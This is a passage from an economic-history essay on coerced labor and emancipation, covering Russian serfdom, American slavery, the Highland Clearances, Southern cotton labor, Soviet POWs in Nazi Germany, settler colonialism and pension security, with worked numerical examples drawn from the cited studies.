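National figures suggest a smaller role for emancipation. *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, a study of Russian economic growth from the 1690s to the 1880s, attributes most changes in income per person to the amount of land per person, and concludes that abolition may have mattered less for later growth than many historians think. Large-scale industry made up only 10 percent of GDP in the 1880s, so even a 37 percent increase in it would have raised GDP by only a few percent. A comparison between provinces measures how much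 the serf provinces gained on the others, so estimating the effect on the whole empire requires further assumptions. The estimate for GDP assumes that trade, transport and other services grew as fast as farming and industry.

The draft's claim that Russia would have been about 50 percent richer in 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820 is even more speculative. The one-time jump in output accounts for 18 percentage points of that, and the rest comes from assuming that growth would also have been faster for the next 93 years.

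### Why effort rose so quickly

According to AEA, three-quarters of the gain came within ten years of emancipation. That is too soon for schooling to have made much difference, and historians agree that Russian farm tools hardly improved before the end of the century. But emancipation immediately fixed peasants' dues by law, whereas before 1861 a landlord could raise them whenever he liked.

Suppose a serf household harvests 100 bushels and owes its lord 40. By carting manure and weeding more carefully, it could harvest 120, and it considers the extra work worth doing for anything over 8 bushels a year. If the dues stay at 40, the household keeps 20 more bushels a year, a gain of 12 after subtracting 8 for the work. But if the lord notices the better harvest and raises the dues to 60, the household gains 12 in the first year and loses 8 in each year it keeps up the extra work after that.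 By the end of the third year, it is worse off than if it had changed nothing. A household that expects this won't do the extra work, and the lord won't learn that the land could yield 120.

This is the ratchet effect, which also led slaves on rice plantations to hide how fast they could work. The lord in this example never profits from his power to raise dues, because the household makes sure there is nothing more to take. If he could commit to raising the dues by only 6 bushels, he and the household would each gain 6 bushels a year. But until 1861 serfs could not represent themselves in court, so nobody could enforce that commitment.

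Nobody recorded how hard peasants worked, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya tested the ratchet effect indirectly. After emancipation, every estate needed a charter setting the rent that peasants would pay until they bought their land. Peasants and landlords agreed on about half of these charters, and officials imposed the rest. Agreement was usually easier where the landlord had kept dues steady for years, because the two sides only had to write down what they already expected. If the ratchet effect explains the gain, yields should have risen little where dues had been steady.

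Output rose only a little. In the draft, the increase was clear in the 25 provinces where fewer than about half of the serfs had agreed to their charters, and too small to detect elsewhere. Former serfs also made better decisions about what to plant. Winter rye often failed in cold years, and after 1861 they adjusted how much they sowed more closely to the weather. They also sold more of whichever grain was expensive and kept the cheaper grain for food and seed.

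These tests support the explanation but do not rule out others. Peasants could have refused a charter for other reasons, such as an unusually greedy landlord. The charters also replaced forced work on the landlord's own fields with a money rent, which would have improved effort even if lords had never raised dues.

The charter evidence also implies that much of the gain did not require freedom. The historian Tracy Dennison studied Voshchazhnikovo, a large estate of the noble Sheremetev family, where the owners set formal rules and kept to them. Their serfs traded actively, and both the family's income and the serfs' living standards rose. Other lords could have had the same gain, but few convinced their serfs that they would keep such rules.

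### The commune and the land

The law of 1861 gave serfs their personal freedom at once and without charge, but it required them to buy the land they farmed. The buyer was the village commune, an assembly of households that had long managed the fields together. In most of Russia the commune could redistribute land among households every so often to keep shares fair.

Redistributing land discouraged households from improving it, much as rising dues had. A household that spent years manuring a strip could lose it to a neighbor. Communes still owed taxes jointly, so they had a reason to keep their members, and they controlled the passports people needed to leave.

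Communes bought their land at different times between 1862 and 1882, which let Markevich and Zhuravskaya separate the effect of the land purchases from the effect of personal freedom. The timing was not random, since a purchase might come sooner where farming was going well. They therefore predicted the timing from landlords' debts. The state deducted any debt a landlord owed it from the purchase money. A heavily indebted landlord had reason to delay, because he would receive little cash and lose rent worth more than the interest on his debt. According to Markevich and Zhuravskaya, nobles had borrowed mostly to live in style, so their debts had little to do with how productive the land was.

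On this basis, the draft estimates that personal freedom alone raised yields in an average province by about 35 percent, and that the land purchases then lowered them by about 15 percent of their 1858 level. In the published article, too, land reform canceled almost half of the gain. The loss appeared where communes redistributed land but not where households kept the same plots permanently. These estimates are less certain than the estimate of abolition's overall effect, because in the draft the harm from land reform is statistically clear only when landlords' debts are used to predict the reform's timing.

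Serfdom's effects also seem to have outlasted the reform. *Long-Run Consequences of Labor Coercion* (Buggle and Nafziger, 2016) uses the same church estates and finds that districts with more serfdom before 1861 are poorer today. This fits the 2018 article's conclusion that emancipation closed only part of the gap.

### Why American output fell

Agricultural output in the American slave states fell by an estimated 33 percent between 1860 and 1880. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch attributed this mainly to freed people working less, not to damage from the Civil War. Women and children in particular left the fields. The statistics overstate the decline because they don't count the work of women who left the fields to care for their own families.

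The contrast with Russia makes sense given how the two groups had worked. Many Russian serfs farmed their own plots and paid dues, so they could hold back effort without anyone noticing. Field hands in cotton gangs were watched too closely to do this, and they stopped doing the extra work when they were no longer forced to.

Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, accept that output fell but argue that emancipation still made the economy much more efficient. They measure economic surplus, which is the value of output minus everything it cost anyone to produce, including the costs that slavery imposed on the enslaved. Owners did not bear most of those costs.

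Their calculation needs three numbers, each per person per year, with children included:

- *w* is what a free farm worker earned, about $40.
- *r* is what a slave cost the owner, about $60. Half was food, clothing and shelter, and half was the return the owner needed on the purchase price.
- *c* is what slavery cost the enslaved person.

In a competitive market, owners buy slaves until the last one produces just what he or she costs, so a slave's output is also *r*, and a free worker's output is *w*. Freeing one person changes output by *w* − *r*, a loss of $20. It changes costs by *w* − *c*. The gain is therefore

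(*w* − *r*) − (*w* − *c*) = *c* − *r*.

The free wage cancels out of the calculation, so the result depends on how far the cost to the enslaved exceeded the cost to the owner, and no ledger records *c*.

Hornbeck and Logan estimate *c* in several ways. After the war, planters who wanted to keep the gang system had to offer about 2.5 times the ordinary wage, and few people accepted even that. This puts *c* at $100 or more. Adding $80 for the hours when slaves were not working but still could not do as they liked brings it to $180.

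The largest estimates use the "value of a statistical life," which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an additional 1 percent risk of dying each year for 150 percent more pay, the implied value of a life is 150 times annual income. With an income of $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest.

The table applies the formula to 4 million enslaved people and an American GDP of $4.17 billion in 1860.

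| How the cost of slavery is valued | *c* | *c* − *r* | Gain as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang work | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus nonworking hours | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Life worth 100 years' income | $280 | $220 | 21% |
| Life worth 150 years' income | $420 | $360 | 35% |
| Life worth 200 years' income | $560 | $500 | 48% |
| Life worth 150 years of the average American's income ($130) | $1,365 | $1,305 | 125% |

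The headline range of 4 to 35 percent, equal to 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the time, runs from the first row to the fourth. It reflects different choices about which harms to count and how, and does not measure statistical error. The low end counts only the pace of work, leaving out whippings, the sale of family members and all other harms. The high end treats enslavement as equivalent to losing one's life, using data on people who accepted small risks of death in exchange for pay. Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that this could be too high or too low, and note that many former slaves said they would rather die than return to slavery.

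The low estimate also depends on the price of slaves. A $30 return at 7 percent implies an average price of about $430, but the market price in 1860 was closer to $750. Hornbeck and Logan think buyers were paying partly for expected growth. If the calculation uses the full $750, *r* rises to about $82 and the low estimate falls below 2 percent of GDP, while the 35 percent estimate falls only to 32 percent.

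This gain would not have appeared in anyone's bank account. At $420, the enslaved person got back $30 in upkeep, the owner kept $30, and the other $360 was a loss to the enslaved person that benefited nobody. By the same arithmetic, an invention such as the cotton gin could leave the country worse off if it drew more people into slave labor. Whether to call this "productivity" is partly a question of words, but leaving out *c* assumes that the suffering of 13 percent of the population counted for nothing. Even the lowest estimate of *c* reverses the conclusion that emancipation was an economic loss.

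### If freed people could have moved

Hornbeck and Logan assume that freed people earned what free farm workers in the South earned. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, ask what would have happened if freed people could have moved anywhere. Their model covers every county in the United States in 1860 and three kinds of work: farming, manufacturing and services. Free workers choose where to live, what job to do and how hard to work. Owners make all these choices for slaves, to maximize profit.

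To find out how much owners took, Allen and colleagues used the payrolls of US Army forts, which hired free workers and slaves for the same jobs. The forts fed the slaves and paid their owners 18 percent less than they paid free workers, so the owners received about 82 percent of the value of the work.

In the model, ending slavery raises GDP by 9.1 percent. Southern farm output falls by 29 percent, close to the actual decline after the Civil War, but Northern farm output grows by 24 percent and American manufacturing by 27 percent as freed people move to more productive places and jobs. The gain to the enslaved is equivalent to a pay raise of about 1,200 percent. Choosing how much to work is worth a 361 percent raise, keeping their earnings another 81 percent, and choosing their job and location another 55 percent. Together, these gains multiply to about 12.9 times the original pay (4.61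 × 1.81 × 1.55). Free workers lose 0.7 percent because more people compete for jobs in the places they prefer, and slaveholders lose all their profit.

The predicted rise in GDP is compatible with the fall observed in the South, because the model assumes that freed people could move freely and most could not. Southern states passed laws to keep them on plantations, and white violence, family ties and lack of money kept many where they were. After the war the Black population did not spread across the country as the model predicts, though other movements between jobs and regions matched it well. The model also assumes that the economy would have been fully efficient without slavery, which probably inflates the gain. The 9.1 percent is best read as an estimate of what emancipation could have added to GDP under equal freedom of movement.

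### Why the enslaved could not buy their way out

A slaveholder deciding whether to free someone applied Domar's test, comparing his own surplus with and without force, and had no reason to consider any of these totals. By Hornbeck and Logan's figures, he would have given up $30 a year for each person he freed, and the whole benefit would have gone to someone else. At $750 each, 4 million slaves were worth about $3 billion to their owners, or nearly three-quarters of a year's GDP.

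According to an old economic argument associated with Ronald Coase, a slave should be able to buy freedom at a price that leaves both slave and owner better off if freedom is worth more to the slave than slavery is to the owner. Some people in skilled trades did buy their freedom, but most could not.

Slaves had no savings and could not borrow, which is the usual explanation for why they did not buy their freedom. But a loan would probably not have been enough. If a bank had lent an ordinary field hand $430 at 7 percent, the interest alone would have been about $30 a year. A free worker earning $40 a year would have had $10 left to live on, while even a slave's upkeep cost $30. To pay the interest and still have $30 to live on, he would have had to keep producing $60 a year, as he had under slavery.

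Freedom was worth far more than $430 to that person, but most of its value was in rest, safety and keeping a family together, and nobody can pay a former owner with those. Hornbeck and Logan point out that planters also could not have paid free people enough to become slaves. When neither side can afford to buy out the other, the outcome depends on who holds the rights to begin with, so the fact that slavery continued is not evidence that it was efficient.

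An owner also could not rely on a slave's promise to pay after being released, because the slave could leave once he was free. A lender could have seized only his labor, which would have meant forcing him to work again. A slave who paid in advance faced the same risk as the potter, that the owner would keep the money and not free him.

Russian peasants had no property to borrow against, so the government lent them the money to buy land and made each commune responsible for its members' payments. This secured the loans, but it also gave communes a reason to keep people from leaving. Part of the harm from the land reform thus came from the way the government secured loans to people without property.

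In principle a government could also have taxed the gains from emancipation to pay slaveholders. Interest at 7 percent on $3 billion would have cost $210 million a year. If GDP had risen by 9.1 percent, as Allen and colleagues estimate, the government would have had about $380 million a year in new income to tax. If output had fallen by $20 for each person freed, as Hornbeck and Logan assume, income would have fallen by $80 million. Paying for abolition this way was therefore possible only if freed people could move to better jobs, which few Southern slaveholders wanted to allow.

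### Who ended it, and who paid

Owners rarely gained by freeing people, and the enslaved could not pay owners to free them, so ending coercion on a large scale usually took a government or an army. The people who had been coerced often bore the costs.

| Place | What forced the change | Who compensated the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti | A revolt by the enslaved that began in 1791 and defeated the French army | Haiti, from 1825, under threat from French warships |
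| Prussia | Reforms from 1807, after Napoleon defeated the Prussian army | Peasants, in land or money |
| British colonies | An act of Parliament in 1833, after a mass campaign and a slave revolt in Jamaica | British taxpayers, and former slaves through unpaid work |
| Russia | An imperial decree in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War | Peasants, over 49 years |
| United States | Union victory in the Civil War in 1865 | Nobody, except in Washington, D.C. |

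Russian rulers had discussed freeing the serfs since around 1800 without doing it. Then Britain, France and their allies beat Russia in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, and the government concluded that the country had fallen dangerously behind. Fear of revolt also mattered. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II warned the Moscow nobility that it would be better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below.

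To protect the nobles' incomes, the state advanced them 80 percent of the agreed price of the land, and peasants repaid the state in fixed annual installments. On average, peasants received less land than they had farmed as serfs. The installments were meant to last 49 years, but after a revolution the government canceled the payments due from 1907 onward.

Britain paid its slaveholders £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending and a little under half of the slaves' assessed value. The former slaves received no compensation. The 1833 abolition act also required most of them to keep working for the same masters as "apprentices", without pay for much of the week, for up to six years. Parliament ended this early, in 1838. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023) links the success of the British abolition campaign to industrialization, which changed who held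 power in the country. Planters could no longer prevent abolition, but they still had enough influence in Parliament to secure compensation.

Very few British voters owned slaves, so it was easier for them to support freeing other people's. In the United States, slaveholders governed their own states and had great influence over the national government. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free their slaves gradually. Most of their congressmen refused, partly because they doubted Congress would provide the funds. Congress did compensate owners in Washington, D.C., which it governed directly, paying up to $300 a slave. Elsewhere, slaveholders who had rejected compensation received no payment when their slaves were freed.

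Legislatures in the northern states had ended slavery earlier without a war, but those states had few slaves. Several of these laws freed only children born after a certain date, and first required them to work for their mother's owner into their twenties, in effect compensating the owner with their own labor.

### Landowners who gained from freeing workers

Prussia is the best-studied case in which some of the powerful may have wanted free workers. Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues argue in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labour Emancipation* (2025) that industrialization changed what was profitable for the elite. Much industrial work requires care that is hard to get by force, as tending vines does, so elites who had invested in physical capital, such as water mills, gained by giving workers a reason to do the job well.

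The wheat farm from the opening section shows how capital can change whether a landowner hires or coerces. When the town offered 30 bushels, hiring left the landowner 10 and coercion left 12. Suppose the landowner builds a mill, where a willing worker produces 60 bushels' worth of flour and a coerced one, who lets the stones wear and the grain spoil, produces 44.

| | Output | Cost of the worker | Surplus |
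|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker in the field | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Coerced worker in the field | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Free worker at the mill | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Coerced worker at the mill | 44 | 20 | 24 |

Free workers cost the landowner 10 bushels more than coerced workers in both the field and the mill, but they produce only 8 bushels more in the field and 16 more at the mill. The same landowner therefore does better with coerced workers in the field and free workers at the mill.

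The pattern across Prussian counties fits this argument. Where elites owned more physical capital early in the nineteenth century, serfs were later freer in practice, because more of them had bought out their obligations. An earlier version of the study, *Capital-Skill Complementarity and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2017), emphasized skills instead. People who own their labor have more reason to get an education, and educated workers make machines more profitable. In that version, the elite gave up coercion even though it had once been profitable.

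The argument explains how quickly emancipation proceeded better than why it began. Prussia's king issued the first edict in 1807, a year after Napoleon's victory at Jena, when the state urgently needed money and soldiers. Mills can help explain why lords then settled with their peasants sooner in some counties than in others. Counties with many mills may also have had more trade and richer peasants, who could better afford to buy out their dues.

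Prussian lords were also compensated for freeing their peasants. Under rules issued in 1811, peasants with hereditary rights to their farms could gain full ownership by giving the lord a third of the land, and those with weaker rights had to give up half. A lord could end up with a larger estate and neighbors who needed wages. In Russia's Baltic provinces, landowners freed their serfs between 1816 and 1819 and kept all the land. The former serfs could refuse to work for any particular landowner, but because they owned no land, most still had to work for one.

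## When the work was no longer wanted

The Baltic landowners gave up little by freeing serfs who owned no land. Domar expected crowding to end slavery in much the same way. He wrote that once free workers cost little more than slaves, owning people becomes pointless and the slaves "become free provided they stay poor."

Freedom on these terms also releases the landowner from obligations. Domar points out in a note that a landowner who hires workers, or rents to tenants on limited leases, can choose the best of several applicants. That is harder with slaves, or with serfs protected by custom. In many places, a lord could not easily evict a serf.

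In Domar's crowded society, everyone can find work that pays for their food. People are worse off if the land has a use that needs hardly any of them. Sheep farming takes a lot of land and few workers, and Domar wondered whether its spread had kept serfdom from returning to England after the Black Death. The figures did not support the idea. Legal exports of English wool and woolen cloth fell from 12 million pounds in weight in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400, and by another 12 percent by 1450. Sheep did replace crops and people in the sixteenth century, when Thomas More complained that they were devouring men, but English peasants were already free by then.

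Domar's model does not cover what happens to people whose work the land no longer needs.

### Sheep in the Scottish Highlands

From the 1760s, landlords in the Scottish Highlands began renting whole glens to sheep farmers and evicting the tenants who had raised cattle and grown oats there. These evictions, the Highland Clearances, went on until the 1850s. The invented figures below show why a landlord would do this even if the land produced less afterward.

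| | Thirty tenant families | Sheep farm with a few shepherds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's output | £360 | £330 |
| Living costs, wages and the farmer's profit | £270 | £80 |
| Rent to the landlord | £90 | £250 |

The glen produces £30 less under sheep, but the landlord receives £160 more. Thirty families work mostly for the food that keeps them alive, which the landlord sees as a cost. To match the sheep farmer's rent, the families would have to live on £110 a year instead of £270.

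The most notorious clearances took place on the Sutherland estate in the far north between about 1807 and 1821. Karl Marx put the number of people removed at 15,000, but later historians have generally put it between 6,000 and 10,000. In 1814, men working for the estate's agent Patrick Sellar burned the timbers of houses in Strathnaver so that the tenants could not return. Sellar stood trial in 1816 for the deaths of people he had evicted, and the jury acquitted him.

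Yet the census counted about as many people in Sutherland in 1821 as in 1811, a little under 24,000. The estate had moved most of the evicted families to small plots on the coast, where it wanted them to fish. On the west coast and in the islands, landlords wanted people to gather and burn seaweed for kelp, an alkali used in making soap and glass. Kelp sold for as much as £20 a ton during the Napoleonic Wars. Landlords often kept the new plots, called crofts, too small to feed a family, so that the tenants would have to take this work.

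Landlords who needed kelp workers did not want them to emigrate, so they lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which set standards for food and space on emigrant ships and more than doubled the fare to Canada. The act also had a humane purpose, since conditions on the ships were terrible. But many of its Highland supporters were evicting people from the glens while trying to keep them from leaving the country.

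After the wars, cheaper alkali from abroad and from chemical works ruined the kelp trade, and Parliament repealed the restrictions on emigration in 1827. Potato blight struck in 1846. Tenants could not pay rent, and under a law of 1845 landlords had to contribute to poor relief. Many landlords now paid for people to leave. The historian T. M. Devine estimates that landlords helped more than 10,000 Highlanders to emigrate in the decade after the blight. Some emigrants had little choice. In 1851, witnesses on the island of South Uist said that the landlord's men had chased down and tied up tenants who refused to board a ship for Canada.

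The law did little to protect tenants' hold on their land. Most had either no lease or a one-year lease. A landlord could evict them by giving 40 days' notice before the May term day and, if they stayed, getting a court order. Tenants believed that long occupation gave clan members a right to land, but no court enforced that right. When people in Ross-shire tried to drive the sheep out in 1792, the government sent soldiers.

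Tenants could lose their farms, but landlords could not legally kill, sell or starve them. During the potato famine, churches, charities and the government sent food, and some landlords paid for relief themselves. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, on the island of Skye, ruined himself feeding his tenants. Far fewer people died in the Highlands than in Ireland, where the same blight led to about a million deaths, although Ireland also had many more people. Emigration gave families somewhere to go and let landlords remove them, in most cases without open violence. Population growth would have pushed many people out even without sheep farming.

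Crofters won secure tenure in 1886, long after the kelp trade had collapsed. Their labor was worth no more to the landlords than before, but the Third Reform Act of 1884 had given many of them votes that mattered to the government. They had also held rent strikes and occupied land. In the 1885 general election, Highland constituencies elected several MPs who campaigned for crofters' rights. The Crofters Act, passed the next year, banned most evictions and set up a commission to fix fair rents.

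### Cotton planters and their workers

Planters in the American South needed their workers for much longer. Cotton ripens over several weeks, and until the middle of the twentieth century people picked nearly all of it by hand. After emancipation, planters tried to keep their workers through laws against vagrancy and against hiring away another planter's labor. They also offered loans, housing, medical care and help with the courts.

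Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, describe this as an unwritten contract in which workers exchanged faithful service for goods they could not buy. The arrangement saved the planter money because loyal workers needed less supervision and left less often. The most important of these goods was protection from violence, according to the description of their later book (Alston and Ferrie 1999). Black workers valued this protection because they lacked civil rights. A review published by the Independent Institute notes that the patrons came from the same privileged class that had created the laws and customs that made patrons necessary.

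Government aid threatened this arrangement because a worker with a federal pension would need a planter's goodwill less. Alston and Ferrie argue that southern legislators resisted the early welfare state in the 1930s to keep farm labor cheap and dependent. The Social Security Act of 1935 left farm and domestic workers out of its old-age pensions, which excluded about two-thirds of Black workers. Southern members of Congress also removed a requirement that state aid to the elderly poor be enough for "decency and health." The historian Larry DeWitt disputes part of this account, arguing that officials excluded farm workers mainly because collecting payroll taxes from farms seemed impractical. Most of the excluded workers were white. His objection does not apply to the fight over aid to the elderly poor, which did not depend on payroll taxes.

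Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. Planters no longer needed a loyal workforce all year, and Alston and Ferrie argue that they therefore stopped providing paternalism and stopped blocking the federal programs that could replace it. Congress extended Social Security to regular farm workers in 1950, made food stamps permanent in 1964 and created Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, in 1965. Federal programs could even benefit planters by supporting old workers in their place.

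The timing fits this argument, but other things changed too. The civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 weakened the planters' hold on southern politics, so the planters might have lost these fights even if they had kept up their opposition. Some local officials also kept using aid to control people. In the winter of 1962–63, Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing federal surplus food to about 22,000 people, most of them Black, while activists were registering Black voters there.

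Many workers suffered between losing the planter's support and getting the government's. When Congress extended the minimum wage to large farms in 1967, planters in the Mississippi Delta replaced many of the remaining field hands with weedkiller. Several counties had also switched from free surplus food to food stamps. Families had to pay for the stamps in those years, and some had no money at all. Senators Joseph Clark and Robert Kennedy visited the Delta that April and found hungry children. Federal programs later grew, partly because of the publicity.

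The mechanical cotton picker was not the main reason Black southerners left. They had been moving north in large numbers since the First World War, and the machine alone probably accounts for no more than a quarter of the migration of the 1950s. Planters had once fought to keep their workers, but they did not try to save the jobs from mechanization. Heinicke and Grove find that southern social institutions did little to slow the machine's spread.

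Sometimes the workers left first, and planters then brought in machines. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2013) studies the Mississippi flood of 1927, which broke the levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. In the flooded areas of the three worst-hit states, the Red Cross housed 45 percent of the Black population in camps, which local planters in effect controlled. Guards made Black men work on the levees, sometimes without pay, and beat those who tried to leave. Planters applied to the Red Cross to have "their" labor returned, but many families went north instead.

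Hornbeck and Naidu's model shows what the planters lost. A planter has to pay a Black worker only

*w*<sub>home</sub> = *w*<sub>North</sub> − *a* − *m*,

where *w*<sub>North</sub> is the wage available in the North, *a* is the value of the planter's protection, and *m* is the cost of moving, spread over the years. Suppose the northern wage is 100, protection is worth 15 and moving costs 25. The planter then pays 60. The flood had already forced people from their homes, which made moving on cheaper, and the abuse in the camps destroyed their trust in planters' protection. If *a* falls to 5 and *m* to 10, the planter has to pay 85. A machine that does the same work for 75 was a waste of money before the flood and is a bargain after it. But the planter's costs have still gone up by 15.

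The data from 163 counties fit this account. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen about 14 percent in flooded counties relative to similar counties that stayed dry, and it did not recover. By 1940 the value of farm machinery was between 46 and 81 percent higher in the flooded counties, depending on which other differences between counties Hornbeck and Naidu allowed for. This gap kept widening, though it should have closed as other counties bought new equipment if the flood had only forced planters to replace old equipment. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed no similar change.

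Land values did not jump after the flood, as they would have if investors had expected the change to make planters richer. Planters could have bought tractors at any time but had preferred cheap labor. Mechanized farming produced more per person, but landowners had good reason to resist losing their workers.

### Soviet prisoners of war

Governments set some limits on what the Highland landlords and the southern planters could do to people. Nazi Germany recognized no such limits in its treatment of Soviet prisoners of war. *Soviet POWs in Wehrmacht Camps* (Kobylarz-Buła, 2023) reports that historians most often put the number captured at 5.7 million, of whom 3.3 million died. About 2 million had died by the end of March 1942, nine months after the invasion.

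German leaders expected to win within months and bring their own soldiers home to work. They saw Soviet prisoners as racial inferiors and communist agitators who would eat food that Germans needed. The Labor Ministry disagreed because it forecast at least 800,000 unfilled jobs even after a victory. The historian Rolf Keller follows the half million prisoners whom the army took to Germany in 1941 in his essay in *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004). That August, Hitler stopped the first transports and allowed only 120,000 of the prisoners to work in Germany.

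Many Soviet prisoners in the camps slept in holes they had dug in open fields. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the army set an official ration of 2,200 calories a day for those who worked, too little to live on for long, and many received 700 at most. A district official in northwestern Germany reported that men sent to drain marshes ate grass and produced 10 to 20 percent as much as the French prisoners before them. He urged the government to feed them more. Employers had to pay the army the same fee for a Soviet prisoner as for a French one, so starving workers often cost more than they produced. One steelworks complained that ten Soviet prisoners could not load a wagon that two Frenchmen could load in a shift.

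On October 31, 1941, with the war dragging on and labor short, Hitler ordered the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners and said they would need enough food to work. The authorities raised the rations of working prisoners to nearly the level for other nationalities, but cut the rations of those who could not work. In November the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, acknowledged that prisoners who did not work would starve. The number at work in Germany rose briefly, then fell because the prisoners were dying.

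| Date | Soviet prisoners at work in Germany |
|---|---|
| October 1, 1941 | 112,400 |
| Mid-November 1941 | 225,000 |
| February 1942 | 150,000 |
| August 1944 | About 700,000 |

The city of Bremen received 600 prisoners on October 22. By December 8, half were dead, and the city sent the rest back. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, planned to build an industrial empire on the labor of 375,000 Soviet prisoners and received only about 30,000. Of 10,000 sent to Auschwitz that autumn, 945 were alive in March. By then, between 220,000 and 250,000 of the half million men brought to Germany had died.

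The army issued new rules in March 1942 that were meant to keep prisoners fit for work, and the death rate fell. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor* attributes the improvement to the labor shortage and dates Hitler's approval to January 1942. But Keller's account shows that Hitler had already called for better feeding in October 1941, before the worst of the dying. Deaths would have fallen in the spring anyway, because the weather was warmer, the typhus epidemic was ending, the weakest men were already dead, and there were fewer prisoners to feed.

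Historians also disagree about why so many prisoners died. Christian Streit, who wrote the first major study, emphasized the army's willing participation in an ideological war. Christian Gerlach puts more weight on food policy, and argues that in the autumn of 1941 officials deliberately let prisoners who could not work starve. Others emphasize the collapse of supply after the army captured more than a million men within a few weeks. These explanations overlap, because the army had made few preparations for prisoners whose survival it did not value.

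The need for labor clearly explains why the government brought more prisoners to Germany and why the rules changed, but it explains much less about how well the prisoners ate. Kobylarz-Buła finds that their food and housing did not improve much despite the orders, and that the authorities did not raise rations substantially until the spring of 1944. Deaths from hunger and disease rose again in 1943 and 1944. Even when demand for labor was highest, the government protected the work it could get from a prisoner, and men who became too sick to work went back to the main camps, where many died.

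The Holocaust is the strongest evidence that the need for labor alone does not explain German policy. In January 1942, after his Soviet workers had died, Himmler ordered the concentration camps to prepare for up to 150,000 Jewish men and women as forced laborers. Over the rest of that year, the SS murdered millions of Jews in occupied Poland, many of whom could have worked, though the labor shortage postponed some people's deaths.

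German firms did not always gain from forced labor. Hayes and colleagues cite a construction company in Nuremberg that calculated in 1941 that using prisoners to move stone cost more than hiring free Germans. At the chemical company IG Farben's site near Auschwitz, a huge slave workforce did only about 15 percent of the construction. Hayes argues that many firms took forced workers to show the regime that they were doing all they could to meet its targets. A government or company may therefore keep people alive as laborers for political reasons even when their work is unprofitable, and it may also kill people whose work would be profitable.

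### Wanting the land instead of the people

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory on the difference between taking people's labor and taking their land. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), he argued that European settlers in Australia and North America mainly wanted territory. The people living there were in the way, so settlers followed what he called a "logic of elimination." They killed and expelled people, but they also removed children from their families and absorbed people into settler society, since either would reduce the number of people with a claim to the land.

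Wolfe's best evidence is the way Americans defined race. Slaveholders wanted more slaves, and the law made any child of an enslaved mother a slave, whoever the father was. Later rules counted anyone with any known African ancestor as Black. For Native Americans, officials often used a minimum fraction of Indian "blood," so intermarriage reduced the number of people who counted as Indian. These definitions enlarged the Black population and shrank the Indian one, as Wolfe's theory predicts if settlers wanted Black people's labor and Native Americans' land. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into plots for families and opened the "surplus" to settlers. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934.

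The contrast is not always this clear. Colonists in Carolina enslaved tens of thousands of Native Americans and shipped many of them to other colonies. California passed a law in 1850 that let settlers force Native people to work, while militias were killing them for their land. The historian Robin D. G. Kelley objects that Wolfe's scheme leaves out Africa, where settlers wanted both land and labor. In South Africa, the Natives Land Act of 1913 confined Black landownership to about 7 percent of the country. This gave white farmers both land and workers, since people with too little land had to earn wages.

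Wolfe also counts so many policies as elimination, from massacre and removal to offers of citizenship, that it is hard to say what evidence would count against his theory. The theory largely leaves out Indigenous people's own power. Settlers wanted the land throughout, but they signed treaties with nations that could fight, and broke many of those treaties after the balance of force had changed.

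Wolfe's distinction still helps explain what happened on cattle stations in northern Australia. For decades, ranchers there took the land but relied on Aboriginal stockmen, whom they paid little or nothing beyond rations. The workers' families could therefore stay on their own country, though their work gave them no right to it. In 1966 an industrial tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen in the Northern Territory should receive equal wages from December 1968. Ranchers were also starting to use helicopters, trucks and better fencing. Many ranchers dismissed their Aboriginal workers and drove whole communities off the land. A federal law of 1976 gave some Aboriginal groups in the territory legal title based on traditional ownership.

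### People who do not work and keep what they own

In many countries, however, large numbers of people do no paid work and nobody takes their property. Pensioners own homes and shares, children inherit money, and people with severe disabilities receive an income from the state. Americans aged 70 and over own roughly 30 percent of the country's household wealth. The International Labour Organization's *World Social Protection Report* (2024) estimates that almost 80 percent of people above retirement age receive a pension. Some writers cite the security of retirees as a reason to think AIs would leave human property alone.

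Votes are an obvious explanation. Older people vote at high rates in most democracies, and politicians who propose cutting pensions often regret it. South Africa's old-age pension shows what can happen to people without votes. When the government extended it to Black Africans in 1944, they received less than a quarter of what white pensioners did. The amounts became equal in 1993, a year before the country's first election in which adults of all races could vote.

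But pensions also exist where voters have little power. Germany created the first national pension system in 1889 under Otto von Bismarck, who hoped to draw workers away from the socialists. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) found that democracies and nondemocracies spent similar shares of national income on pensions, after adjusting for income and the age of the population. Even a dictator may find it useful to support the old, because the workers and soldiers he depends on have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

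The law gives pensioners less security than many of them suppose. In 1956 the United States deported Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant who had once belonged to the Communist Party, and stopped his Social Security pension, although he had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the decision and ruled that workers have no property right to future benefits, which Congress may change. Private property has stronger legal protection. Yet Congress has rarely cut the benefits of people already retired, and most pensioners are safe because too many voters would object.

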